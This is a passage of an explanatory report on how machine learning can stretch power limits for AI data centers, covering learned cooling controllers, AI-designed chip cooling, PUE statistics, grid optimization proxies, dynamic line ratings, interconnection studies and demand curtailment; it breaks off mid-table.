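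By 2018, Google's software was controlling cooling equipment directly in several data centers. Over nine months, its reduction in electricity used per unit of cooling grew from 12% to around 30%. The comparison was with each site's past performance, so the figure could include the effects of repairs, weather or other changes. One operator was impressed that the system had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water, which saves electricity, but at a time when the site has power to spare.

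The best-controlled test took place outside data centers. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane, a maker of cooling systems, at a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The learned controller and Trane's rules ran the chiller plant on alternate days for about three months, so both ran in similar weather. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the campus was the 9% site. Trane had tuned its rules before the trial, so savings over an average plant would probably be larger.

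Meta avoided experimenting on live servers by training its controller in a simulator, a physics-based model of the building that calculates how temperature, air pressure and energy use respond to weather, server load and settings. Starting from recorded conditions, the software tries many airflow settings in the simulator and trains a neural network to choose settings like the ones that worked best. The simulator can include weather that the building has never experienced, and it can prepare a controller for a new data center, such as an AI site, that has no records yet.

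In a pilot that began in 2021, the network directly set the airflow in one of Meta's data center regions. Meta reported in 2024 that the network had reduced the supply fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4%, on average, while temperatures stayed within limits. Meta compared the new airflow with what its original rules would have set, but did not describe a controlled trial like the one with alternating days.

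### Learning from logs alone

Zhan and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of past records, to build a controller without a simulator or risky trial and error. Their data came from a commercial data center in China, where sensors in the server rooms logged around 80 numbers every two to five minutes. A room has up to 11 air-cooling units, and the controller sets the fan speed and water valve of each, choosing up to 22 values at once.

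The method first represents the room as a graph in which each sensor and each cooling unit is a point. Lines connect nearby sensors to each other and each cooling unit to the sensors whose temperature it affects. A graph neural network then passes information along these lines, so its prediction for one aisle depends mostly on nearby equipment. A general-purpose network would have to learn the room's layout from the data.

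The next step is a requirement called time-reversal symmetry. The software compresses the state of the room and the settings into short lists of numbers. One network predicts how the state will change over the next interval, and another starts from the later state and predicts the change back. If the first predicts a change of *f*, the second should predict −*f*, and training penalizes any mismatch:

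**mismatch = (forward change + backward change)²**

Zhan and colleagues justify this requirement by noting that the basic laws of physics have the same form when time runs backward. Heat in a server room doesn't flow backward, though, so the requirement is easier to understand as a consistency check. A network that has only memorized noise in the records is unlikely to pass in both directions, which helps when there are few records.

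The controller also needs a score to maximize. In slightly simplified form it is:

**score = constant − a × (fan speeds cubed) − b × (valve openings) − c × (heat penalties)**

The fan term reflects the cube law, and the valve term penalizes wasteful use of cold water. Each heat penalty has the form ln(1 + e^(T − limit)), where T is a measured temperature. The penalty is about 0.007 at five degrees below the limit and about 5 at five degrees above it. The controller can therefore save energy with little penalty while the room is cool, but incurs a large one if the room overheats.

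In the last step, the controller chooses the settings. A known weakness of offline learning is that the software may greatly overestimate the benefit of an untried setting and can't detect the error. The controller therefore maximizes its estimate of the long-run score, minus one penalty for moving far from the settings in the records and another for settings that fail the time-reversal check. The second penalty lets it depart somewhat from the records where its model of the room still looks reliable.

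The operator first let the system control four cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them. Between January and December 2024 it ran for over 2,000 hours in two server rooms without breaking a safety limit, and reduced the cooling units' energy use per unit of server energy by 14–21%. The cooling units' energy use fell from about 4.4% of the servers' to between 3.4% and 3.7% in one room, and from 6.0% to about 5% in the other. The total saving was therefore only around 1% of the servers' energy use.

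Even that 1% needs qualification, because the ratio covers only the units in the room, not the chillers. The controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which moves a little of the work to the chiller plant. The largest savings, 20–21%, also came from tests in late October and November, while the conventional controllers used for comparison had run in May. A comparison of two successive 14-day periods in June and July is more convincing. In that comparison, the learned controller used less energy at every level of server load, and its advantage grew as the load rose.

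Zhan and colleagues also built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where they could tolerate failures. Some competing methods saved energy but let the cold aisle get too hot. Their own method stayed within the temperature limit. It saved noticeably less energy when they removed the time-reversal requirement.

### Why the percentages are hard to compare

Uptime Institute, a data center research and certification firm, warns in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that reported savings are not always directly comparable and may do little to help operators predict savings at their own sites. The trials above support this warning.

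| Trial | Energy it measured | Compared with | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Gao | Cooling at a live Google site | Same site with the system off | Up to 40% |
| Gamble and Gao | Electricity per unit of cooling at Google | Past performance | About 30% |
| Luo and colleagues | Chiller plants at two sites | Tuned rules on alternate days | 9% and 13% |
| Meta | Supply fans in one region | Original rules | 20% |
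| Zhan and colleagues | Air-cooling units in two rooms | Conventional controllers at other times | 14–21% |

A 20% saving on fans is much less electricity than a 20% saving on all cooling. Savings also depend on the quality of the old controls, since a badly tuned system leaves more to save. The two largest savings in the table have the least published detail.

Some recent results are lower. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a project of Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, found savings of up to 4.09% over conventional control in case studies on a real data center's cooling system. The system trains several controllers in a continuously updated simulation of the cooling plant and tests each proposed change there before an expert approves it.

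Ten years after Google's announcement, there are still few public trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms. Companies that use such systems have a reason to keep quiet about them, to avoid giving away an advantage. Many operators are also wary. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 31% said they would let a well-trained AI control equipment settings such as cooling setpoints, down from 35% a year earlier.

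### Liquid cooling leaves less to save

Most of these trials involved air-cooled servers or ordinary buildings. Jadhav and Liu's study of Frontier is more relevant to AI sites. They modeled its cooling system, checked the model against a year of measurements taken every ten minutes, and calculated the best pump speeds and water temperatures for each interval. They found that the real pumps ran at roughly one fixed speed in winter and another in summer. The typical flow was 1.5 times what Frontier needed, which under the cube law takes about 3.4 times the pumping power.

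Better settings would have saved 27.8% of Frontier's cooling energy, even with limits on how quickly pumps and temperatures could change. Reducing the flow alone would have saved 20.4%. Both figures are calculated, and nobody has run Frontier this way. Jadhav and Liu did not need machine learning to find these savings. They used a standard optimization method with ordinary equations for heat and flow, so conventional engineering could also achieve much of the saving that a learned controller could find here.

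Frontier's pumps and tower fans used 1,814 megawatt-hours in the year, while the computer gave off 7–12 MW of heat most of the time. Cooling therefore took about 2–3% as much energy as computing, and saving 27.8% of that cooling energy would free less than 1% of the amount the computer uses.

*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) turned a related model of Frontier into a public test environment for learned controllers. The controllers can change the cooling towers' water temperature, the temperature and flow of liquid to each cabinet, and the valves that divide the liquid between groups of servers. In simulation, reinforcement learning reduced cooling-tower energy by 13% and kept the servers at the right temperature 95.6% of the time. Without control of the individual valves, a learned controller kept them at the right temperature only 64.9% of the time. Operators of a real data center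 would want a figure much closer to 100%, so finer control may help with reliability as much as with energy.

### Cooling hardware and coolants designed with AI

AI can also help design cooling equipment. The best-publicized example is microfluidics, in which liquid flows through tiny channels cut into the back of the chip. The liquid almost touches the hottest parts of the chip, which are separated from a conventional cold plate by several layers of material. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft develops breakthrough chip cooling method* reports that Microsoft worked with the Swiss startup Corintis, which used AI to refine the shape of the channels. Microsoft also used AI to map where a chip gets hot so it could direct the coolant more precisely.

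Microsoft's *Microfluidic cooling* (2025) reports that, in laboratory tests, the channels removed heat up to three times better than cold plates and reduced the maximum temperature rise of the silicon in a GPU by 65%. These figures probably describe the same result, because a chip that sheds heat three times as easily warms up by about a third as much. The 65% applies to the rise in temperature above the coolant, though some news reports wrongly applied it to the temperature itself. Neither figure measures how much AI contributed, because Microsoft compared its channels with cold plates, not with channels that people had designed without AI.

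Cooler chips could save electricity by allowing warmer coolant. If a chip must stay below 90 °C and runs 50 °C hotter than its coolant, the coolant can't be warmer than 40 °C. If that difference falls by 65%, to 17.5 °C, the coolant could in principle be as warm as 72 °C, and a cooling tower could remove the heat in any climate without a chiller. This saves nothing at a site where cooling towers already do all the cooling. Microsoft forecasts that microfluidics will improve PUE. insideHPC's *Microsoft* (2025) also reports that the channels must be deep enough for liquid to circulate without clogging, but not so deep that they weaken the silicon.

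The benefit may be greater inside the server than in the cooling system. Better heat removal would let designers pack chips more densely or run them faster, so each building could do more computing but would also use more power.

Microsoft has also used AI to search for coolants. In May 2025 it announced that its Discovery research platform had helped find a prototype coolant for immersion cooling, in which servers sit in a bath of liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. The company emphasized that the search took only about 200 hours. That is evidence of how quickly AI can help find a material, but a data center would still have to measure what the coolant saves.

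### Why the average PUE misleads

How much a site can gain from these methods depends on its current overhead. The most quoted figure for overhead is the average PUE, which Donnellan and colleagues put at 1.52 in 2026, but it is a poor guide to AI sites. The average fell quickly from 2.5 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014 as operators made cheap improvements, such as separating hot air from cold, and has changed slowly since.

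The survey counts each data center once, so a company's old server room counts as much as a site a thousand times larger. More than a quarter of respondents work in data centers over 15 years old. The average PUE for respondents' largest sites was 1.45, and nearly a quarter of respondents worked at sites below 1.3. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports that weighting the answers by size lowers the average to 1.36. Even the weighted average includes many sites with no AI equipment. Only about 6% of respondents said their most common rack, the cabinet that holds servers, draws 30 kilowatts or more, a level that high-end AI racks easily exceed.

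The survey's figures are also annual averages, not peak PUE. These two errors partly cancel, because a frontier site is more efficient than the average data center but less efficient on its worst day than over the year. The default peak values from the previous calculations, 1.4 for most AI sites and 1.2 for very large cloud companies, are therefore more useful. The 1.4 may still be a little high, because Epoch AI averaged two figures to get it, and only the lower one, SemiAnalysis' 1.35, is specific to AI data centers.

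PUE also doesn't account for water use. Evaporating water on site can often lower a data center's PUE, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a 2026 comparison funded by Amazon Web Services. Some sites with a very low PUE save electricity by using more water, which a site in a dry region may not be able to do.

### The most a 1 GW connection could gain

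With a 1 GW connection, IT power is 1,000 MW divided by peak PUE. A site at 1.4 has 714 MW for computing and loses 286 MW to overhead. If it cuts all of its overhead by 20%, the 0.4 watts of overhead per watt of computing become 0.32, PUE falls to 1.32 and IT power rises to 758 MW:

**gain = 1.40 ÷ 1.32 − 1 ≈ 6%**

For a site with a PUE of 1.2, the same 20% cut lowers PUE to 1.16 and adds about 3%. The table shows the same calculation for some of the published results.

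| Change to a site with a 1 GW connection | IT power at peak PUE 1.4 | IT power at peak PUE 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 714 MW | 833 MW |
| Save 1% of IT power, as Zhan and colleagues did | 719 MW (+0.7%) | 840 MW (+0.8%) |
| Cut overhead by 15%, as Evans and Gao reported | 746 MW (+4.5%) | 855 MW (+2.6%) |
| Cut overhead by 20% | 758 MW (+6%) | 862 MW (+3%) |
| Cool with no energy at all, if cooling is three-eighths of overhead | 800 MW (+12%) | 889 MW (+7%) |
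| Remove all overhead | 1,000 MW (+40%) | 1,000 MW (+20%) |

The last row is a limit that no cooling system can reach, because overhead also includes lighting and the losses in transformers and backup power systems. The three-eighths figure comes from one Google site in 2016, so it is only a rough guide. Cooling probably takes a larger share at most other sites, and on hot days. Water-cooled chillers can be up to twice as efficient as air-cooled ones, according to Epoch AI, and a controller can't change which kind a site has.

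A 6% gain is still about 43 MW, enough to power roughly 20,700 of Nvidia's GB200 chips with their servers and networking, which would cost about $1.1 billion. Software gains can also come quickly. The improvement from Google's direct control rose from 12% to 30% in nine months, while a new transmission line takes over ten years. But the gain is mostly one-time. A site that has lowered its peak PUE from 1.4 to 1.32 has less overhead left to cut, and most new AI sites will start from a lower value.

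### The hottest hour

All of these gains depend on the controller saving as much at the site's peak as it does in the trials. If it cut overhead by 20% in every hour except the hottest 100, and saved nothing in those, the grid connection would still have to cover the same peak demand.

Some evidence suggests that savings shrink when they matter most. Luo and colleagues found that their controller saved less in hot weather and when the cooling load was high. They attribute this to equipment running close to its maximum, which leaves few choices. If every chiller has to run at full power, there is nothing to optimize. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study of a data center in the tropics, where a learned controller saved 5.5% at partial load and 3% at full load.

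Other results suggest the opposite. Zhan and colleagues found larger savings at higher server loads, although they measured only the units in the room. In the Frontier calculation, savings were 33% in summer and 17% in winter, because the real pumps ran much too fast from May to October. Whether savings are available at the peak seems to depend on why the old controls waste energy. Rules that overcool a site in hot weather leave room for savings at the peak, while a well-tuned plant that needs all its equipment does not. Even in the Frontier model, the pumps reached their maximum in a few intervals and the water still got slightly warmer than the researchers wanted.

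Reliability is a further problem. If a site adds chips because a learned controller has lowered its peak power use, it depends on that controller to stay within the limit of its grid connection. Systems like Google's fall back to the old rules when something goes wrong. If that happens on the hottest afternoon, the site will need more power than its connection can supply. A careful owner would therefore count only part of the saving as capacity for more chips.

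The owner could also install the extra chips and slow them down when cooling needs the power. In the example with 100 bad hours, a site with 6% more chips would have to reduce its computing power by about 6% during those hours, losing less than 0.1% of the year's computing. Yearly savings can therefore support almost as much extra computing as savings at the peak, if the site's operators are able and willing to slow the chips on hot afternoons.

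## Machine learning for power lines and grid connections

Better cooling lets a data center do more computing with the electricity it already has, but a larger gain would require more electricity from the grid. Many power lines carry much less power than they physically could, and new power plants wait years for permission to connect. Engineers have tried using machine learning to solve both problems. Estimates of how much more power the existing grid could provide range from almost nothing to hundreds of gigawatts, mostly because they count different things.

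### Why lines run below their physical limit

On many lines the limit is heat. Current warms the wire, and a hot wire stretches and sags toward the ground. The most current a line can safely carry is the amount at which, at its highest safe temperature, it loses heat as fast as it gains it:

**current² × resistance + heat from the sun = cooling by the air + heat radiated away**

The cooling of a power line changes every hour with the wind and the temperature. Grid companies have traditionally ignored this and given each line a fixed rating that is safe on a hot day with very little wind. The World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organization, estimates that almost all lines with fixed ratings could carry at least 10% more power 90% of the time.

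A reliability rule called N−1 lowers the usable capacity further by requiring the grid to keep working after the sudden loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a power plant. Suppose two identical lines, each able to carry 500 MW, connect a power plant to a city. Together they could carry 1,000 MW, but if one failed at that level, the other would have to carry twice its limit. The operator therefore limits the pair to about 500 MW. Wires take minutes to heat up, so an operator who can reroute power quickly after a failure can run the lines somewhat closer to their limits.

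### The optimal power flow problem

Within these limits, the grid operator has to decide how much each plant should generate. Engineers call this the optimal power flow problem. It asks for the lowest total cost of generation that meets these conditions:

- at every bus (a point where lines, plants or customers connect), the power generated minus the power used equals the power leaving on the lines;
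- every plant stays between its minimum and maximum output;
- no line carries more than its rating.

The operator can't choose which way the power goes. It spreads over every path between two points, with more of it on the easier paths. In a simplified version of the problem, known as DC, the flow between buses *i* and *j* is:

**flow = B × (θᵢ − θⱼ)**

Here *B* measures how easily the line carries power, and θ, the voltage angle, describes the timing of the alternating voltage at each bus.

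In an example network, three buses, A, B and C, are joined in a triangle by lines with the same *B*. A plant at A can generate up to 300 MW for $20 per megawatt-hour, and power from a plant at B costs $60 per megawatt-hour. A data center at C needs 300 MW. The lines A–C and B–C can each carry 300 MW, but A–B can carry only 40 MW.

Power from A can reach C directly or through B. The path through B is twice as long, so it takes a third of the power. If plant A supplied all 300 MW, 100 MW would flow from A to B, two and a half times that line's limit. A third of plant B's output takes the opposite route, through A, and cancels some of this flow. The limit therefore becomes:

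**(output of A − output of B) ÷ 3 ≤ 40 MW**

Since the two outputs must add up to 300 MW, plant A can supply at most 210 MW and plant B must supply the other 90 MW. The cheap plant has 90 MW that nobody can use, although the direct line from A to C carries only 170 MW of its 300 MW capacity.

| State of line A–B | Plant A | Plant B | Cost per hour | Most that C could use if plant B did not exist |
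|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 300 MW | 0 MW | $6,000 | 300 MW |
| Limit of 40 MW | 210 MW | 90 MW | $9,600 | 120 MW |
| Limit raised by 25%, to 50 MW | 225 MW | 75 MW | $9,000 | 150 MW |
| Switched off | 300 MW | 0 MW | $6,000 | 300 MW |

As long as plant B has capacity to spare, the congested line only makes electricity more expensive, which matters little to an AI company. The line limits the data center's size only when there isn't enough generation on the data center's side of the bottleneck, as in the last column.

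The full version of the problem, known as AC, also requires finding the voltage at every bus, and its equations multiply voltages by sines and cosines of the angles. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) note in *ML-OPF-Bench* that operators often use the DC version instead because the AC one takes too long to solve repeatedly on a large network. The solving time is also hard to predict. In *GridSFM* (2026), Bhan, Yang and colleagues report that a conventional solver took 24 seconds on a synthetic Texas grid of about 2,000 buses at normal demand, and 83 seconds when demand was less than 10% higher.

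### Neural networks that imitate the solver

The usual way to speed this up is to solve thousands of cases with a conventional solver and train a neural network on the results. Given the demand at each bus, the network predicts how much each plant should generate. This takes milliseconds, but nothing guarantees that the prediction stays within the limits.

Liu and colleagues compared about a dozen such methods on standard test systems with 30, 118 and 300 buses, using 10,000 solved cases for training and 1,000 for testing. On the AC problem with 118 buses, a plain neural network predicted the plants' output with an average error of 0.3%. The whole calculation, including the resulting flows, took 11 milliseconds. The error rose to 87% when they tried the same neural network on a heavily loaded, congested version of the system.

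That failure is partly due to the test. The congested version also has different operating limits, and most of the networks take only demand as input, so they could not account for the difference. But limits on a real grid change too, for instance when a line is out for repair. Networks trained with penalties for breaking physical limits did no better, because they had learned the limits of the training cases. Better answers are also worth most on a congested grid, since without congestion the operator can simply run the cheapest plants.

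Only two of the methods kept violations low in the congested test, and both run a conventional optimization after the neural network. One, for the DC problem, moves the network's answer to a nearby one that meets all the limits. The other, for the AC problem, checks the network's answer and passes it to a solver if it fails the check. On the 118-bus system, the AC method took 564 milliseconds, about 50 times as long as the network alone. On the 300-bus system, the solver failed to find a valid answer in 108 of the 1,000 ordinary test cases.

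In *Constraint-Informed Active Learning for End-to-End ACOPF Optimization Proxies*, Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025) worked on the training data instead. Their software looks for cases in which the grid reaches new combinations of limits. With the same training budget, the resulting neural networks handled unfamiliar cases better than those trained on conventionally sampled cases.

Another approach uses the network's answer as a starting point for the solver, which then does the checking. Bhan and colleagues trained a fairly small neural network on 54 grids of 500 to 4,000 buses and adapted it to each test grid with 100 solved cases. On a synthetic 10,000-bus grid not in the original training set, the solver finished 90% of cases within 87 iterations, down from 295. At about half a second per iteration, that is roughly 45 seconds instead of two and a half minutes. The typical speedup was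 7.6 times on the Texas grid and 3.3 times on the 10,000-bus grid, but there was almost none on a third grid with 6,470 buses. Without the 100 extra cases, the solver finished no cases on the 10,000-bus grid from the network's starting points.

These speedups are small compared with the factors of hundreds or thousands reported in other papers. Bhan and colleagues explain that those papers often compare a neural network that answers many cases at once with a solver that produces a finished, valid answer to each. Even from a perfect starting point, the solver needed a median of 26 iterations to confirm the answer.

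Easier problems allow larger speedups with a guarantee on solution quality. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) combines learned models with a solver for economic dispatch, a simpler problem than the AC one. The learned models produce a proposed plan and a lower bound on the cost of any possible plan. If the proposed plan's cost is close enough to that bound, the software accepts the plan. Otherwise it calls the solver. On a 1,354-bus system, this method ran over 100 times faster than the solver alone, and every plan was guaranteed to cost at most 0.5% more than the best one.

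A faster solver doesn't by itself add power. In the triangle, it would find the same 210 MW answer sooner. Speed is more useful when engineers need to check many cases, such as every possible failure of a line or plant. *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies* (2026) describes this screening as a main use of the learned models. An operator who can check more cases may be able to keep smaller safety margins, and a planner can study more proposed connections.

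Grid operators are cautious about using AI for live decisions. The International Energy Agency (IEA) surveyed operators in 13 countries for *Energy and AI* (2025) and found that only 23% used AI in real-time operations, mostly for forecasts, while 54% used it to plan the grid's development and nearly 70% used it for maintenance and operational planning. The IEA points out that AI systems often don't account for physical laws, and that current systems are poor at documenting the reasons for decisions, which regulators require operators to do.

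### Line ratings that follow the weather

Dynamic line rating replaces a line's fixed limit with one that changes with the weather. The IEA says lines can typically carry 20–30% more than their maximum rating about 90% of the time. Idaho National Laboratory has studied the method since 2010 and found gains of 10–40%, according to the US Department of Energy's *Smart Transmission Tools Modernize America’s Power Grid*.

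None of this requires machine learning. Sensors or weather stations measure the wind and temperature, and the heat equation gives the limit. In 2016, the Idaho laboratory released software that calculates safe limits from weather and operating data.

Machine learning is more useful for forecasting the limit. Operators need these forecasts because they schedule power plants hours or a day ahead. A model trained on past forecasts and measurements can learn, for example, that one stretch of line in a sheltered valley gets much less wind than the regional forecast suggests. That stretch matters because the hottest part of a line sets the limit for all of it. A forecast that is too low wastes some capacity, but one that is too high could overheat the wire, so a careful operator would use a value that the true limit will almost certainly exceed. A more accurate forecast allows a smaller margin,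 which frees capacity.

*AI-Based Dynamic Line Rating for Enhancing Renewables-Gas Complementarity in the Power Sector* describes a machine learning model that predicts the limits of power lines where data about individual lines are scarce. In simulations of the Saudi grid, wind speed was the most important factor in carrying more power.

Dynamic ratings have saved money on real grids. According to the IEA, the American utility PPL saved $65 million in one year by avoiding congestion on a single line, and the Norwegian company Arva saved €30 million by connecting a wind farm without upgrading a line. Equipment typically costs a few hundred thousand dollars per line. But the French grid operator, RTE, estimates that it would get the most benefit from equipping 20 of its lines. The rest of its grid has few bottlenecks that a higher rating would relieve.

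The remaining 10% of the year amounts to 876 hours, many of them on hot, still afternoons, when air conditioners and data centers' cooling systems use the most power. On some of those afternoons, the true limit can fall below the fixed rating, so measuring it improves safety but provides no extra capacity. A data center could rely on the extra power only if it had another source for those hours or could cut its demand.

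### Switching lines off to carry more power

In the triangle, switching off the weak line works better than raising its rating. With A–B out of service, all of plant A's power flows to C over the direct line, which can carry it. But C would then lose plant A completely if the direct line failed.

Finding the right switches on a real grid is difficult because there are so many combinations. The 118-bus test system has 186 lines, and if each can be on or off, there are 2¹⁸⁶, or about 10⁵⁶, possible networks. The operator must also know that the chosen network would survive the loss of any one element.

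Changing how a grid's lines are connected resembles a board game, and researchers have tried reinforcement learning on it. The controller takes the power flows on a simulated grid as input, changes the connections, and receives a reward for keeping the lines within their limits. RTE has held competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network" to encourage such work. The IEA finds that operators of real grids still rely on conventional tools and human expertise for these decisions.

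The IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) compares switching with other ways of getting more capacity from existing lines. In the table, "firmness" means how far an operator can count on the extra capacity in all conditions.

| Method | Extra capacity where used | Share of the world's grid it could cover | Firmness | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic line rating | 20–30% | 5–15% | Low | 1–2 years |
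| Switching (topology optimization) | 5–15% | 10–20% | Medium | 1–2 years |
| Devices that steer power between lines | 10–20% | 10–20% | Medium | 2–3 years |
| Replacing the wires | 50–100% | 1–5% | High | 3–4 years |
| Raising the voltage | 100–200% | 1–5% | High | 4–7 years |

Multiplying the first two columns of figures gives a rough estimate of the gain for the whole grid: 1–4.5% for dynamic line rating and 0.5–3% for switching. The IEA warns against adding such gains together, because several of the methods relieve the same bottlenecks. The methods that depend most on software are quick but provide the least dependable capacity.

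### Studies of new grid connections

Before a power plant can connect, the grid operator must check whether it would overload anything. Engineers add a group of proposed plants to a computer model of the grid and simulate various levels of demand and the failure of each important element. If a line or transformer would overload, they design an upgrade and divide its cost among the developers. Some developers then drop out, which can change the results for everyone else and force the engineers to repeat the study.

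The best-known speedup comes from MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States. MISO spent two years manually studying one large group of projects. Software from the company Pearl Street reproduced the study in 10 days with largely similar results, according to a letter by David Rosner, a member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), that Utility Dive reported in 2025.

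A two-year wait would not necessarily shrink to 10 days, because the software repeated a finished study, while the original engineers also had to collect data and deal with changes along the way. Rosner described the software as automation, and much of the benefit probably comes from automating conventional simulations rather than from machine learning.

Google and its sister company Tapestry have been working with the grid operator PJM since April 2025. According to pv magazine USA's *Grid operator PJM enters collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025), the work is slow partly because whenever someone changes one model of the grid, someone has to make the same change in all the others. In *Our investment in AI-powered solutions for the electric grid*, Google promises to replace dozens of databases and tools with a single model of PJM's network.

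The part PJM has put to use handles paperwork. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* reports that a tool called HyperQ checks applications of up to 6,000 pages for errors and missing requirements in minutes, work that normally takes weeks. According to gentic.news, Tapestry claims to have processed 811 applications in under an hour but has not disclosed how accurate the results were. Checking an application for completeness is also much easier than working out how the proposed plant would affect the grid.

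PJM had already made large gains by changing its rules. It used to study projects one at a time in order of arrival. Since July 2023 it has studied them in groups, giving priority to those that are ready to build and requiring deposits to discourage speculation. By April 2025, it had 67 GW left to process out of about 200 GW in the transition to the new system (PJM, 2025). PJM told Power Magazine that a full cycle still takes about two years with its existing automation.

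### Why one estimate is 175 GW and another is 7

The most quoted figure for AI's potential on the grid is the IEA's estimate that AI could unlock up to 175 GW of transmission capacity in existing lines. The estimate appears in *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, a web summary of the agency's 2025 report. IEA authors wrote in RiEnergia that this is potentially more than the growth in data centers' power needs to 2030.

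The full report, however, gives a range of 115–175 GW, attributes all of it to dynamic line rating, and notes that this technology "does not necessarily rely on AI". AI's role is to help operators decide how best to use the extra capacity. The share of the 175 GW that depends on AI is therefore unknown and could be small.

*What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, is far less optimistic. It estimates how much capacity various reforms could add by 2030, including only 0–7 GW, or slightly more, from grid-enhancing technologies such as dynamic line rating, switching and devices that steer power.

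The estimates differ partly because the IEA's covers the world and RAND's covers the United States. The United States uses about 13% of the world's electricity, and 13% of the IEA's range is roughly 15–23 GW, still at least twice RAND's 7 GW.

The rest probably comes from what the two organizations count. The IEA adds up what lines could carry in favorable weather. RAND counts the net capacity available to the grid, which a higher line rating increases only if a power plant at one end has unused output and the other end has a shortage. Power that crosses three lines also needs capacity on all three, so a gigawatt of extra line capacity can deliver much less than a gigawatt to a customer. RAND's 2030 deadline matters too, since it expects little from a technology that utilities have few reasons to install by then.

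Other published figures use still other measures:

| Estimate | Where | What it counts | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 | World | Extra capacity on existing lines from dynamic line rating | 115–175 GW |
| IEA, 2026 | World | Waiting projects that could connect thanks to better use and upgrades of existing lines | 450–700 GW |
| RAND, 2026 | United States, by 2030 | Available capacity from grid-enhancing technologies | 0–7+ GW |
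| RAND, 2026 | United States, by 2030 | Available capacity from reforming grid connections | 65–130 GW |

The IEA's figure of 450–700 GW is so large partly because it includes new wires and higher voltages, and partly because it counts the full capacity of every project that could connect, including solar and wind farms that often produce much less. A figure of more than 80 GW for the United States, which Energy Central repeats from Reuters, also includes replacing wires. RAND's range is the better guide to AI-driven improvements to American lines, though it may be somewhat pessimistic. Even if data centers received all 7 GW, that would be only about 5% of the 148 GW of grid connections they are likely to need in 2030, based on the forecast by Smith and colleagues.

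RAND's larger figure, 65–130 GW from connection reform, mostly reflects changes to the rules rather than faster calculation, though RAND does list manual studies among the problems. One change, surplus interconnection, lets a new plant share the connection of an existing plant that doesn't always use its full capacity. Another lets a new plant take over the connection of one that is closing. Software could help find suitable sites, but regulators and grid operators have to allow these arrangements.

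An earlier RAND analysis gives a rough way to estimate the value of faster studies. If the share of waiting projects that eventually get built rose by one percentage point, the United States would gain about 5 GW of available capacity by 2030. Nobody has measured the effect of faster studies on that share, but an increase of one or two points would add 5–10 GW, similar to RAND's upper figure for all the grid-enhancing technologies.

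### How much of the delay is calculation

The share of a project's wait that faster studies could remove depends on what has to happen afterward. If a solar farm spent two years in PJM's process and two years under construction, instant studies would halve its wait. If the same farm needed a new transmission line that took ten years to build, instant studies would shorten the wait from twelve years to ten.

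Many projects are closer to the second case. CCE Online News reports that an American connection request takes an average of 53 months to process, so there is plenty of room to speed up processing. But it also quotes FERC commissioner Judy Chang, who warned in January 2026 that quicker procedures won't be enough without grid upgrades. PJM was already turning to "post-study obstacles" in September 2024, according to the PJM Inside Lines news page *Interconnection process*. Developers with approval still need local permits, financing, workers and transformers.

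Faster studies could sometimes reduce construction. If engineers can test hundreds of alternatives, they may find a connection point that needs no new line, or a way to use dynamic ratings or switching instead of an upgrade. Avoiding construction may be more valuable than the time saved on the study, but it requires a utility willing to use the cheaper solution.

Utilities often have a financial reason to build lines rather than install sensors that could add capacity. Regulators commonly let them earn a return on the money they invest in equipment. At a return of 10%, a $100 million line would earn a utility $10 million a year, while $300,000 worth of sensors would earn $30,000. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Unlocking Transmission Efficiency Through Grid Enhancement Solutions* attributes the limited use of technologies that could add capacity within months to such incentives and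 poor access to data. Federal support has also weakened. Energy Central reports that the Trump administration ended hundreds of awards that were helping to pay for deployment, and that 13 states have sued to restore frozen funds.

Most of the automation described here is for connecting power plants to the grid, but a data center needs its own connection. New plants help only if they and the power lines to the data center are finished in time. Better software can shorten the connection studies for both plants and data centers, but a data center that needs a new substation still has to wait for the transformers to be built.

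## Data centers that cut their demand at peak hours

A data center can sometimes connect to the grid earlier by agreeing to curtailment, a temporary cut in its electricity use when the grid is short of power. Utilities build many of their most expensive upgrades for a few hours of very high demand each year. A data center that uses less in those hours may not need to wait for the upgrades.

### Why the grid has room for most of the year

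Power companies build enough plants and lines for the highest demand they expect, usually on a very hot or very cold day. The rest of the time, much of this equipment has spare capacity. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, Duke University, 2025) covers 22 American balancing authorities, the organizations that keep supply and demand equal in each region. Average demand was 53% of peak demand, and no region was above 61%.

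A new data center normally asks for firm service, which lets it draw its full power at any hour, including the peak. The utility then has to plan for the site to draw full power on the day of the year when demand is highest, which often requires new transformers or lines.

### The Duke estimate of 76 GW

Norris and colleagues calculated how much new demand each region could serve without exceeding the highest summer and winter peaks it had already handled. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and added the same amount of new demand to every hour. Whenever the total went over the seasonal peak, the new customers had to make up the difference:

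**cut = existing demand + new demand − seasonal peak**

Suppose a region's summer peak is 100 GW and new data centers draw a constant 10 GW. When everyone else uses 85 GW, the data centers run normally. At 96 GW they have to cut 6 GW, and at 100 GW they have to stop drawing from the grid.

For each year, the researchers divided the total of these cuts by the energy the new customers would have used running nonstop. They then adjusted the new demand until this share, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen limit.

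| Share of energy given up | New demand the grid could serve | Hours a year with any cut | Average length of a cut |
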